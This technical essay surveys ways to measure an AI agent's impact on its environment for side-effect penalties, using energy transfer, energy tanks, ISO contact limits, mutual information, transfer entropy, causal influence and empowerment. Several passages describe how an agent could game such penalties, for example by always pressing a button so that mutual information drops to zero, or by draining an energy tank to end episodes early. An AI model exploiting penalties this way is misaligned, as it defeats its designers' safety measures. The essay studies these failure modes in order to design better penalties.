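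The arm has to push the vase with $0.4 \times 2 \times 9.8 = 7.84$ newtons, which does 2.35 J of work over 0.3 m.

Finally, the engineer checks that the totals balance. If nothing else supplies energy, the amount that crossed the boundary should equal the gain in the objects' kinetic energy $K$ and potential energy $V$, plus the heat $Q$:

$$W = \Delta K + \Delta V + Q.$$

The vase ends at rest at the same height, so all 2.35 J should appear as heat in the vase's base and the tabletop. If the logged heat doesn't match, a contact is missing from the log or a recorded force is wrong.

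Sensors on real robots often miss contacts. For example, a force sensor at the wrist detects contact at the hand but not at the elbow. Force times velocity also measures only mechanical energy transfer, so a robot that warms a room or powers a device through a cable needs separate entries for heat and electrical power.

### Drift and friction losses

Even a simulator's totals rarely balance exactly, because it advances time in steps. Zanella and colleagues show that the energy the motors supply can still be calculated exactly if their torques stay constant during each step. For step $k$, it is $\tau_k^\top (q_{k+1} - q_k)$, however long the step is. The simulated motion, however, is usually approximate. For a mass on a spring, the simplest method (Euler's) multiplies the total energy by $1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2$ at every step, where $\omega$ is the natural frequency and $\Delta t$ is the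 step length. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, a mass of 1 kg and steps of 0.005 s, the system gains about 5% more energy every second, even with no outside force acting on it.

Better methods reduce this drift to almost nothing. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) computed reference motions for a projectile, a pendulum and a spring, with energy drifts of only $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$. They then trained a diffusion model, a neural network that generates each next state by refining random noise, to imitate these motions. Its average squared error on the pendulum was only 0.00034, but the pendulum's energy fluctuated 36,000 times as much as in the reference motion. For the other two systems, the factors were 7,500 and 23,000. These fluctuations occurred even though a correction after each step nudged the motion back towards its initial energy. An agent trained inside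 such a learned simulator could receive penalties for energy changes that came from prediction errors.

Many simulators slow a sliding object without recording where the energy went, so the engineer has to add the heat separately, as friction force times sliding distance. Otherwise, ordinary friction looks the same in the log as a missing contact. On hardware, joint friction and worn bearings add losses that the simulator did not include. As a precaution, the engineer should measure the energy left unaccounted for on runs where the agent does nothing, and disregard transfers smaller than that.

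### Worlds without energy

Most gridworlds don't model energy. A box in a grid has a position but no mass or velocity, and moving it one cell takes one action, however heavy a real box would be. The designer can assign masses and forces, but the penalty then measures the designer's choices, because these numbers don't affect what happens in the grid.

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Some patterns behave much like moving objects. The best known, the glider, always has five live cells and travels diagonally across the grid. But two gliders can collide and leave the grid empty, so any positive quantity that gliders carried would vanish with them. The rules also destroy information about the past, since many different patterns lead to the same next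 one. Unlike Life, a few similar systems conserve their number of live cells.

When the conserved quantities are unknown, a program might find them from recorded motion. According to the overview in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026), some existing methods search a prescribed list of mathematical functions, some require the equations of motion, and one works without a model or accurate timing. In *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers*, Doshi (2025) uses one network to learn the dynamics from noisy data, another to propose formulas, and a numerical check to test them.

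The usual approach is to train a network to output a number that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) trains such a network ten times from different starting points, keeps the best, and fits a formula to its output. A final filter rejects formulas that vary too much along a trajectory or too little between trajectories. On nine simulated systems, this method found the conservation law in all four that had one and reported none in the five that Ray classes as having none. It needed only 50 to 100 trajectories for most systems, but it relied on Ray to choose candidate functions for the formula that suited each system.

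A network can, however, learn a constant quantity other than energy. When Bukowski and colleagues trained a network only for constancy, its output had almost no correlation with the true energy of the pendulum or the spring ($R^2$ below 0.001) and a moderate one for the projectile (0.71), because any function of the energy is also constant. When they added a weak hint, the true energy at the start of each trajectory, $R^2$ rose to at least 0.996. Without that hint, a designer gets a number in unknown units that may not increase when the energy does.

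Such a quantity can be far from anything physical. One of Ray's four systems is the Lotka–Volterra model, in which the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles. The model conserves the sum of one expression for the prey and another for the predators, so when one expression rises, the other falls by the same amount. This formally resembles an exchange of a conserved quantity, but it would be odd to penalize an agent for changing that sum and ignore the number of animals that died.

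Friction limits these methods too. In an ordinary room, moving objects slow down and stop, so their mechanical energy isn't conserved. A method that avoids false discoveries should therefore report no conserved quantity unless the recordings also include heat.

### The choice of reference frame

Kinetic energy depends on who measures the velocity. Suppose that a launcher fixed to the floor accelerates a 1 kg ball from rest to 2 m/s. In the room's frame, the ball gains $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 2^2 = 2$ J. To someone moving alongside at 2 m/s, the ball first moves backwards at 2 m/s and then comes to rest, so it loses 2 J. Its momentum increases by 2 kg m/s in both frames. In general, if the second frame moves at velocity $\mathbf u$, the two energy changes differ by the product of that velocity and the change in momentum $\mathbf p$:

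$$\Delta K' = \Delta K - \mathbf u \cdot \Delta \mathbf p.$$

Ignoring heat, the launcher's battery loses 2 J in either frame. For the moving observer, the floor moves backwards, and the recoil speeds it up very slightly. Because the floor is so massive, even this tiny change in speed adds 4 J to its energy. The ball loses 2 J, so the net gain is the 2 J that the battery supplied. The choice of frame therefore changes how the energy is divided among the objects, and an impact penalty depends on that division.

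The obvious remedy is to use the frame of the surface on which most objects rest, such as a building's floor or a ship's deck. The robot's own frame would be a bad choice for a robot on wheels, because a box that it carried away in its gripper would be stationary in that frame.

Some energies are the same in every frame because they depend only on relative velocities. The heat from sliding the vase, for example, depends on how fast the vase moves relative to the table. A penalty could use only these energies, but it would ignore the kinetic energy that a robot gives to a thrown ball until the ball hits something.

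The other option is to measure momentum, whose change does not depend on the reference frame. But momentum has a direction, so transfers to the left and to the right cancel unless the engineer adds their magnitudes. The total also depends on how long a push lasts. A robot that leans on a wall with 20 N for a minute transfers 1,200 N·s of momentum and no energy, whereas the moving ball received 2 N·s.

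Leaning illustrates a more general difficulty. Lupher (2009) objects in *A physical critique of physical causation* that the conserved quantity theory does not account for static causal interactions. If a robot holds a door shut while someone tries to open it, the door doesn't move, so force times velocity is zero. The door's momentum doesn't change either, because the person's push and the robot's cancel. A force sensor would register the robot's push, but no object's energy or momentum would show that the person failed to get through the door.

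### Which joules came from the agent

Suppose a robot and a person push a cart together and each adds 5 J. The cart then knocks over a lamp and passes 4 J to it. Physics provides no way to determine how many of those 4 J came from the robot. As James Clerk Maxwell wrote, "we cannot identify a particular portion of energy" or follow it as it changes form. The philosopher Dennis Dieks used this point against transfer theories of causation. If energy has no identity over time, it seems that nothing can be transferred from cause to effect. Dowe avoids the notion of transfer for the same reason.

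In *Physics’ Contribution to Causation*, Kistler (2021) defends the stronger view that a transfer of some amount of a conserved quantity is both necessary and sufficient for causation. He replies to Dieks that an amount can be transferred without being a thing that persists. Money, for example, can move between bank accounts although no particular coin does. For Kistler, energy passes from region $A$ to region $B$ if and only if a field carrying energy propagates along a path between them, at no more than the speed of light. The conservation law then guarantees that $B$ gains some amount that $A$ loses.

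This argument relies on a conservation law that holds for whole regions, and general relativity has no such law for strongly curved spacetime. Kistler accepts this restriction and claims only that transfer realizes causation where spacetime is approximately flat. Spacetime is approximately flat everywhere a robot is likely to work.

Kistler's reply is convincing that a transfer took place. Energy passed continuously from the robot's hand through the cart to the lamp, so the robot's push was a cause of the lamp's fall. But neither the reply nor any further physics determines how to divide the 4 J between the robot and the person. At the agent's boundary, the robot's contribution is definite once the frame is fixed, because the force and velocity at its hand determine its 5 J whatever the person does. Beyond that boundary, the designer needs a convention. One could attribute half of the 4 J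 to the robot, in proportion to its contribution, or all of it, on the grounds that the agent should be careful with shared objects too.

### Energy tanks and flow limits

Robotics engineers already restrict the energy that a learning robot may use. They do this to keep robots stable and people safe, not to limit a robot's impact on its environment. But their work shows that an agent can learn under an energy limit that the engineer computes from the agent's actions.

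The central notion is passivity. A passive robot can't put out an unlimited amount of energy, so it remains stable in contact with any object that is itself passive. Engineers can enforce this with an energy tank, a number in the control program that stands for the energy the robot may still spend. In the version that Zanella and colleagues use, the tank starts at level $e_0$ and changes at every step by

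$$e_{k+1} = e_k - \max\big(0,\; \tau_k^\top (q_{k+1} - q_k)\big).$$

When the tank is empty, the program sets the motor torques to zero. Because of the maximum in the formula, energy that the motors absorb, for example when the robot lowers a weight, is not added to the tank. An impact penalty would need a similar rule, since a robot could otherwise offset one disturbance by braking something else.

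Zanella and colleagues first added an energy tank to an existing policy that opens doors. They ran the policy 100 times and filled the tank with the most energy it used in any run. When they disturbed the arm with an outside force, the tank stopped the robot once it was empty, while the robot without a tank could keep spending energy without limit. An empty tank is therefore also a warning that something unusual has happened.

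In a second experiment, they trained agents to swing a pendulum upright and ended the episode if the energy tank ran out. The agents with a tank learned more slowly but reached the same reward and accuracy, using less energy than agents trained without one. During training, the agents without a tank at times used almost 50 times as much energy. The reward had to be non-negative, because an agent that loses reward at every step might learn to empty the tank to end the episode early. Subtracting an impact penalty can easily make the reward negative, so combining the penalty with such a cut-off carries the same risk.

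A limit on the total does not prevent a sudden burst of energy. Engineers therefore add a flow limit, which restricts the power drawn from the tank. If $P$ is the power that the controller is about to draw and $P_{\max}$ the limit, the program multiplies the motor torques by

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P_{\max}}{P}\right) \quad \text{for } P > 0.$$

At twice the permitted power, for instance, the program halves the torques.

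### A maze that the robot explores by touch

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, tested both limits on a robot arm that must find its way out of a maze without seeing it. The agent knows the position of the hand and the forces on it, and finds the passage by bumping into walls. In simulation, three loose balls lie in the way. The agent receives a bonus for reaching the exit and loses reward for its distance from the exit and for hard collisions. The episode ends if the contact force exceeds 40 N.

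The controller moves the hand as if a spring connected it to a target point. At each step, the agent moves the target by up to 3 cm in each horizontal direction and sets the spring's stiffness. The energy tank supplies power equal to the spring's force times the hand's velocity, so stiffening the spring while the hand moves drains the tank. When the tank is empty, the program blocks further changes in stiffness, but the arm can keep moving with the old value.

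The experimenters compared four configurations by training the agent with or without energy limits, then running the finished policy with or without a filter that enforces them. They left the filter off during training because it would have corrected the agent's wasteful actions before it experienced the consequences. Instead, breaking a limit ended the episode, and a separate network learned to predict these violations.

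Tighter limits generally led to fewer successes during training because they kept the agent from exploring. The flow limit had the stronger effect and also eliminated violations of the force limit. Zhang and colleagues then tested selected policies without the filter, each under the limits it had trained with. They ran 100 episodes for each of three random seeds.

| Limits in training | Mazes completed per 100 (mean and standard deviation) | Violations in all 300 episodes |
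|---|---|---|
| Force only | 100 ± 0 | None |
| Force, 4 J budget | 91.3 ± 3.9 | 26 of the budget |
| Force, 8 J budget | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 2 of the force limit |
| Force, 8 J budget, 0.7 W flow limit | 62 ± 40.1 | 7 of the budget |

The last policy completed 186 of its 300 mazes, broke a limit in only 7, and did neither in the other 107. The large standard deviation means the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

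The perfect score in the first row is misleading, because nobody checked that policy's energy use. The next test held all policies to the same limits of 6 J and 0.5 W. Without the filter, the policy trained only on force consistently exceeded the 0.5 W flow limit. With the filter, no policy exceeded an energy limit, and the only violations were two by the policy trained with 8 J, both of the force limit. That policy, the 4 J policy and the force-only policy completed all or nearly all of their runs with the filter.

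However, the policies used different amounts of energy. The force-only policy used up its energy budget fastest, while the 4 J policy used the least energy but took longer. The 8 J policy was slightly faster on average than the force-only policy and still used less energy, so the force-only policy wasted some of the energy it used.

Each policy had three attempts on a real arm, with the filter on and no further training. The policies trained with energy limits succeeded every time. The force-only policy failed once, when it pushed too hard at a turn. Three attempts are too few to compare success rates, but the policies' order by rate of energy use matched the simulation, with the force-only policy fastest and the 4 J policy slowest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in absolute rates between the real arm and the simulation to friction and modelling errors.

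These results are encouraging for a penalty in joules because the agents learned to use less of a quantity that the engineers computed from force and velocity. But moving the hand through empty space also drains the tank. The published results cover task completion, force and energy, but not how far the robot pushed the three loose balls. An impact penalty would have to count the movement of the balls and exclude the hand's free movement.

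### Energy limits for contact with people

Standards for robots that work beside people come closer to measuring an effect on the environment, because they limit the energy that reaches a human body. The main one is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, adopts the specification's contact limits unchanged. These limits come largely from a study in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until they felt pain.

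The specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$, which stores the energy $F^2/2k$ when a force $F$ compresses it. Suppose that a robot with effective mass $m_R$ hits a body part with effective mass $m_H$ at relative speed $v$. At the moment of greatest compression, both move together, and conservation of momentum determines their common speed. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is in the spring, so the robot must satisfy

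$$\frac12\, \mu v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \frac1\mu = \frac1{m_R} + \frac1{m_H}.$$

The formula uses only the relative speed, so the limit is the same in every reference frame. If a wall or a table keeps the body part from moving away, $\mu$ equals the robot's mass and the permitted speed falls.

For the back of the hand, the maximum force is 280 N during the first half-second and 140 N afterwards, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). If the hand is trapped, the 140 N limit restricts two common robot arms to 0.13 and 0.16 m/s. At the specification's hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, 140 N corresponds to only 0.13 J.

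An energy tank can enforce such a limit. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) fill the tank with the permitted kinetic energy minus the robot's current kinetic energy, so the robot cannot exceed the limit in free motion. If someone pushes the robot, the program also counts the energy from the push and brakes the robot when that energy would take it over the limit. The limit depends on which body part is nearest the robot. They tested this only in simulation.

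Energy alone doesn't determine how much a contact hurts. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. They also warn against equating passivity with safety, because a passive robot can release a large store of energy in a very short time. In June 2025, ISO began a project called *Collaborative Safety* to revise the thresholds. A broader draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), would allow 0.18 J per square centimetre for repeated impacts and 1.0 J for those that happen at most once a day, but ISO has since referred it back to the committee. The draft excludes anything that happens after the first contact, such as an injury from a fall.

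That exclusion is reasonable for a standard about contact, but an impact penalty can't adopt it. A robot with an effective mass of 17 kg moving at 0.1 m/s has 0.085 J of kinetic energy, which is within the limit even for a trapped hand. At that speed it can push a vase off a table with less than 8 N of force and stay within the limits for the hand throughout.

### The vase and the box

Suppose the arm slides the vase 0.3 m and this takes it over the edge of the table. The agent does 2.35 J of work, as before. The vase then falls 0.8 m to the floor, which releases $2 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 = 15.7$ J, and it breaks. In another room, the same arm slides a 20 kg box 3 m across the floor, also with a friction coefficient of 0.4. This takes $0.4 \times 20 \times 9.8 \times 3 = 235$ J of work and harms nothing.

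A penalty on the energy that crosses the agent's boundary is therefore 100 times as high for the harmless push of the box as for the push that destroys the vase. A penalty on momentum has the same problem, because the box also receives 100 times as much momentum as the vase if the arm moves both at the same speed.

The vase is a trigger case, since the push releases energy that someone else stored by lifting the vase onto the table. By the time the vase reaches the edge, the agent's 2.35 J have turned into heat, so hardly any of the energy that breaks the vase came from the agent. Kistler notes that critics often use triggers, omissions and interruptions as counterexamples to the transfer theory, and answers them in other work. The obvious correction to the penalty is to count the released energy as the agent's too. The penalty could also leave out the heat from sliding, on the grounds that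 slightly warmer floors don't matter.

| What the penalty counts | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Energy across the agent's boundary | 2.35 J | 235 J |
| The same, plus stored energy released | 18.0 J | 235 J |
| The same, minus heat from sliding | 15.7 J | 0 J |

Adding the released energy is not enough, because the box's penalty is still 13 times the vase's. Leaving out the heat reverses the order, but this fix fails in other cases. If the arm lifts the box onto a shelf 0.8 m high, it stores 157 J in the box, ten times what the vase releases, and harms nothing. If the vase lands on a cushion, the fall releases the same 15.7 J, but the vase survives. The joules measure the work gravity did, which is the same whether or not anything of value broke.

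A simulator can easily record that the vase lost potential energy while the agent wasn't touching it, but not that the push caused the loss. Rerunning the simulation without the push would show this in the vase's case, but it would also reintroduce a baseline. The alternative is a fixed rule, such as attributing a fall to whoever last moved the object. That rule works for vases on tables, but a spring, a gas tap or a dam would need a different one.

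As with the remote-controlled garage door, the amount of energy released can bear almost no relation to the energy used to trigger it. A robot's finger that presses the switch of an electric kettle with 2 N over 3 mm transfers 0.006 J. The kettle's 2-kilowatt heating element then releases 2,000 J every second until someone turns it off. Pressing an identical but unwired switch would release nothing, even though the force and velocity at the fingertip would be the same.

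## Measuring information flow from actions to the environment

Knowing whether the robot pressed a switch lets us predict whether the kettle will boil only if the switch is wired to the kettle. Information theory measures this predictive value in bits, a unit that also works for grids and databases. But the number of bits depends on what else the agent might have done.

### Mutual information and the button

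Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $Y$ it is $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$, which equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y) \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$.

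Suppose that a door opens with probability 0.9 if an agent presses a button and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. Whichever action the agent takes, knowing it leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether the door opens. If the agent presses half the time, the door opens half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the agent presses 99% of the time, the door opens 89.2% of the time, so its entropy is 0.494 bits and the mutual information is 0.025 bits. If the agent always presses, the mutual information is zero because the action is already certain.

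The button works equally well in all three cases, and only the agent's habits differ. An agent that loses reward in proportion to this quantity could therefore avoid the penalty by pressing every time. To prevent this, the designer has to fix a reference distribution over actions and compute the bits as if the agent chose from it. That distribution is still a baseline the designer has to choose, although it describes a range of alternative actions instead of a single course of events.

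Mutual information also has no direction, and a common cause can create it. If a robot lowers the blinds whenever the sun comes out, its actions share information with the temperature of the pavement outside, even though they don't affect it.

### Influence in a particular situation

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent can affect a particular object at a particular moment. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'_j$ of object $j$, given the current state $s$ of the whole environment:

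$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[ D\big(P(S'_j \mid s, a) \,\big\|\, P(S'_j \mid s)\big) \Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, is zero if two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The formula uses this divergence to compare what happens to the object after each action with what happens on average over all actions, then averages the results. Because the formula holds the current state fixed, the sun no longer creates a spurious link between the blinds and the pavement.

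For the reference policy $\pi$, Seitzer and colleagues choose every action with equal probability. They prove that this choice doesn't affect the yes-or-no answer, because a score above zero under one policy is above zero under every policy that gives each action some chance. But the size of the score does depend on the reference policy, and with equal probabilities it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer lists three ways of leaving the button alone, the uniform policy presses it only a quarter of the time, and the score falls from 0.53 to 0.41 bits.

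The score is the same for every action the agent could take in a given situation. In an example from Seitzer and colleagues, a robot arm close to an object moves away from it, and this action counts as a cause of the object's position because another action would have moved the object. *Did I do that?* raises the same problem with a box that an agent merely stands next to. A designer could instead penalize only the divergence for the action that the agent took, a quantity that Seitzer and colleagues use to select actions for exploration. But with a reference that weights the two actions equally, pressing the button and leaving it alone both score 0.53 bits, because both shift the door's probabilities equally far from the average, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone.

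The measure detects possible influence well. Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the mean and variance of an object's next position, then estimated the measure from 64 randomly sampled actions. They tested it in two simulations: an agent that slides an object along a line by bumping into it, and a robot arm that picks up objects. Average precision, which summarizes how many of the flagged states are correct across thresholds, was 0.98 for the sliding task and 0.96 for the arm. Using the simulator's record of contacts instead gave only 0.78 and 0.77. A method that inferred influence from a neural network's attention weights scored 0.44 for the arm, no better than guessing, since 45% of the test states were positive.

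The contact record's low score is less damaging than it looks, because the test rewards methods that detect potential influence. Seitzer and colleagues labelled a state positive if the arm could have reached the object in the next step, whether or not it did. A record of contacts, which is much closer to what Dowe's theory requires, necessarily missed the states where the arm could have touched the object but didn't. A production measure should therefore do badly on this test.

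Detection was harder on data from an arm that moved at random, where only 3.3% of the states were positive. The measure also missed some moments when the arm hovered near the object after a brief touch. It requires a full description of the state, already divided into objects, and a good predictive model. Seitzer and colleagues report that neural networks sometimes struggle to learn how actions affect objects.

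An agent can learn to change this score. With the score as its only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When Seitzer and colleagues added the score to the reward for a task, the agent reached a 60% success rate four times as fast. They also used the score to choose which past episodes the agent should learn from again. This worked at least as well as choosing episodes by the energy the arm had transferred to the object, even though the energy method had access to the underlying physics.

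Later work has mostly continued to encourage influence. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) weights actions by their causal effect on the reward, encourages the agent to gain influence through them, and tests this on 39 control tasks. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025) uses causal action influence to guide exploration in virtual-reality streaming. An impact penalty would instead subtract the score. Because the score depends on the situation rather than the action taken, a robot would lose reward for standing next to a vase even if it never touched it.

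### Transfer entropy and shared causes

Researchers who have only recordings of a system often use transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). Schreiber's objection to ordinary mutual information was that it can't distinguish information that two systems exchange from information that they share because of a common history or common inputs. Transfer entropy therefore measures how much the past of $X$ helps to predict $Y$ for someone who already knows the past of $Y$:

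$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t;\, X_{\text{past}} \mid Y_{\text{past}}).$$

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, show that this quantity isn't a flow. In their example, $X$ is a series of fair coin flips, $Y$ starts with a coin flip, and each later value of $Y$ is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the previous $X$ and $Y$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A lamp with a toggle button behaves this way if an agent flips a coin at each step to decide whether to press. Neither the lamp's past states alone nor the presses alone help predict its next state, but together they determine it completely.

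The transfer entropy from the agent to the lamp is 1 bit, which is all of the lamp's uncertainty. The lamp's past also adds 1 bit for someone who already knows the presses. There is only one bit in total, and the two sources provide it jointly, so it can't be attributed to either alone. James and colleagues trace the error to the assumption that conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence. Conditioning does remove the information that both sources provide redundantly, but it also adds the information that they provide only in combination.

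If a cautious designer attributes the whole bit to the agent because its press was necessary, the bits attributed to separate causes can total more than the outcome's entropy. Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is on when their positions differ, and an agent and a person each set one switch by flipping a coin. The transfer entropy from either switch to the lamp is zero, although the two switches fully determine it. Conditioning on the other switch gives each switch 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, but the lamp has only 1 bit of entropy. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) examines all two-input logic gates and finds that XOR (the lamp's rule) and its negation are the extreme cases. In other gates where both inputs matter equally, transfer entropy still assigns them different amounts. The same problem arose with the 4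 joules that the robot and the person jointly passed to the lamp with their cart, and measuring in bits instead of joules doesn't remove it.

### Prediction and causal effect

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani replaced observation with intervention. Their measure, information flow, uses Judea Pearl's notation $do(x)$, which means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ regardless of what would normally determine it:

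$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} P(x') P(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

Without the interventions, this is ordinary mutual information. With them, the flow from the blinds to the pavement is zero, because setting the blinds by hand doesn't warm the pavement. A second version also holds other variables at set values to isolate the direct effect.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compares information flow with transfer entropy in rule 54, a cellular automaton made of a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. The row settles into a repeating background pattern, and gliders travel across it, much like those in Conway's Game of Life.

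For influence that moves one cell to the right per step, the average information flow was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy was only 0.080 bits, or 0.193 when the calculation also took the cell's other neighbour into account. Most of the difference came from the background, where cells repeat a cycle. Each cell's past already predicts its future there, so a neighbour adds no information. Changing the neighbour would still change the cell, so the causal effect is strong. Transfer entropy was high in the gliders, moving patterns that carry information from elsewhere, whereas information flow was about the same there as in the background.

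Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that transfer entropy measures how much a source helps to predict a cell, while the other measure captures how much changing the source would change the cell. An impact penalty needs this second quantity, the causal effect, because transfer entropy falls when a robot repeats the same damaging action on a regular schedule and the damage becomes predictable from its own history.

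Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer entropy at two cells per step, faster than any influence can travel under rule 54. It was still positive, because the distant cell correlates with a nearer one that does have an effect. Treating this correlation as influence is like treating a shadow as a causal process. Conditioning on the nearer cells reduces transfer entropy to zero, and information flow is also zero. But they needed to know the rule to compute the flow, since some of the necessary combinations of cells never occurred, and a designer with only a robot's logs has no such rule.

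### Cutting an arrow

Interventions on variables can also miss an influence. Suppose that the agent watches the person's switch on the staircase and always sets its own to match. The switches never differ, so the lamp stays off whatever the person does. If we hold the person's switch fixed, the agent's setting never varies, so it conveys no information. If we instead set the agent's switch by intervention and let the person's vary at random, the lamp is on half the time whichever position we choose. Both versions of information flow are zero, even though the agent is preventing the person from turning on the lamp.

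The logic of this example comes from Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, who intervene on the connection instead. They represent a causal system as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and treat an arrow as a wire. To measure the strength of the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, they cut the wire and feed the open end with random values, which occur as often as those of $X$ but are independent of everything else. If $Z$ stands for the other causes of $Y$, then $Y$ now follows

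$$P_{\text{cut}}(y \mid z) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\, P(x'),$$

and the strength of the arrow is the divergence between the original system and the damaged one:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x, z)}{P_{\text{cut}}(y \mid z)}.$$

On the staircase, cutting the agent's wire leaves the lamp on half the time instead of never, which gives an arrow strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prove that arrow strength is never smaller than the conditional mutual information, and equals it when $X$ is independent of the other causes. The difference matters for trained agents because they usually respond to the same state in the same way. Anyone who knows the state can then predict the action, so the conditional mutual information under the agent's own policy is zero. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this by substituting random actions, and show that their score,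 averaged over states, equals arrow strength for any policy that ignores the state.

Arrow strength does not solve the button problem. If the agent always presses, the random values fed into the cut wire are also always "press", so the strength is zero. Janzing and colleagues accept that the strength depends on how often each value of $X$ occurs because they want to measure the influence $X$ actually has, and because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate.

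Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, show that mutual information can be low even when a cause has a large effect. Winning the lottery greatly affects a person's spending, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero. They therefore want measures for specific values of a cause, such as winning, rather than for the lottery as a whole. Pearl's definitions of causal effects do this by comparing the value with a reference value.

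In the button example, the natural reference action is not pressing. The divergence between the door's behaviour after a press and its behaviour without one is 2.54 bits, however often the agent presses. An agent that leaves the button alone scores zero. This measure behaves as an impact penalty should, but it is just the stepwise inaction baseline with the deviation measured in bits.

### Information that an agent only passes on

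An agent that forwards a message affects the recipient, although it didn't write the message. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) separates what a variable adds from what it inherits. In its example, a late train A delays train B, which delays train C. The intrinsic contribution of B is only the delay that B adds to the delay inherited from A.

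To calculate it, they write each variable $X_j$ as a function of its direct causes and a noise term $N_j$, which stands for everything that originates at $X_j$. By substituting these functions into one another, they express the target $X_n$ in terms of noise alone. The contribution of $X_j$ is then the uncertainty about $X_n$ that disappears for someone who learns $N_j$ and already knows a set $T$ of other noise terms:

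$$\text{ICC}(X_j \to X_n \mid T) = H(X_n \mid N_T) - H(X_n \mid N_j, N_T).$$

The information credited to each term depends on which other terms are learned first, so the method averages over all possible orders. For the toggle lamp, this splits the bit equally between the agent's press and the lamp's previous state. The bits now add up, but only by convention.

A variable that only copies its cause has zero intrinsic contribution. If three authors write a document in turn, each contributes only their own section, even though the last author could have corrected all of it. This is sensible for dividing credit but risky for an impact penalty. An agent that passes on an order to delete a database contributes nothing, because it adds no information to the order. More seriously, any agent whose policy is a fixed function of its inputs has no noise term, so its intrinsic contribution is zero however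 much it destroys, and the measure attributes everything to whatever produced the inputs.

The contribution also depends on details that no one could learn from a log of the door. Consider two doors, with the agent again pressing the button at random half the time. The first door does the opposite of what the button signals in 10% of cases. The second follows the button in 80% of cases, jams open in 10% and jams shut in 10%. Both doors open with probability 0.9 after a press and 0.1 without one, but the agent contributes 0.77 bits at the first and 0.67 at the second.

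### Empowerment

Another way to stop the agent's habits from affecting the score is to consider the most information that its actions could convey. Klyubin and colleagues introduced this quantity, called empowerment, in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition for a sequence of $n$ actions and the observation $O_n$ that follows it:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n;\, O_n).$$

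An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and one with the key has more. Newer versions of empowerment let the agent react to what it observes along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses such a version over the whole sequence of states, and notes that it is never smaller than the original. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control that an environment allows in principle from the control that the agent believes it has. A penalty that uses the agent's own model measures the believed control, so it is too small when the agent underestimates its influence.

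*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers penalizing empowerment because a cleaning robot should not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to spill it. The paper also raises three objections. First, empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment rather than how large its effects are. If an agent can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes, its empowerment is at most 1 bit, because it has two options. Second, if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, empowerment is at its maximum, although hardly anything happens. A record of ten actions with four options each would hold 20 bits, twenty times the score for the power cut. Third, an agent could lower its empowerment by breaking a vase, because it would lose the option of breaking it later.

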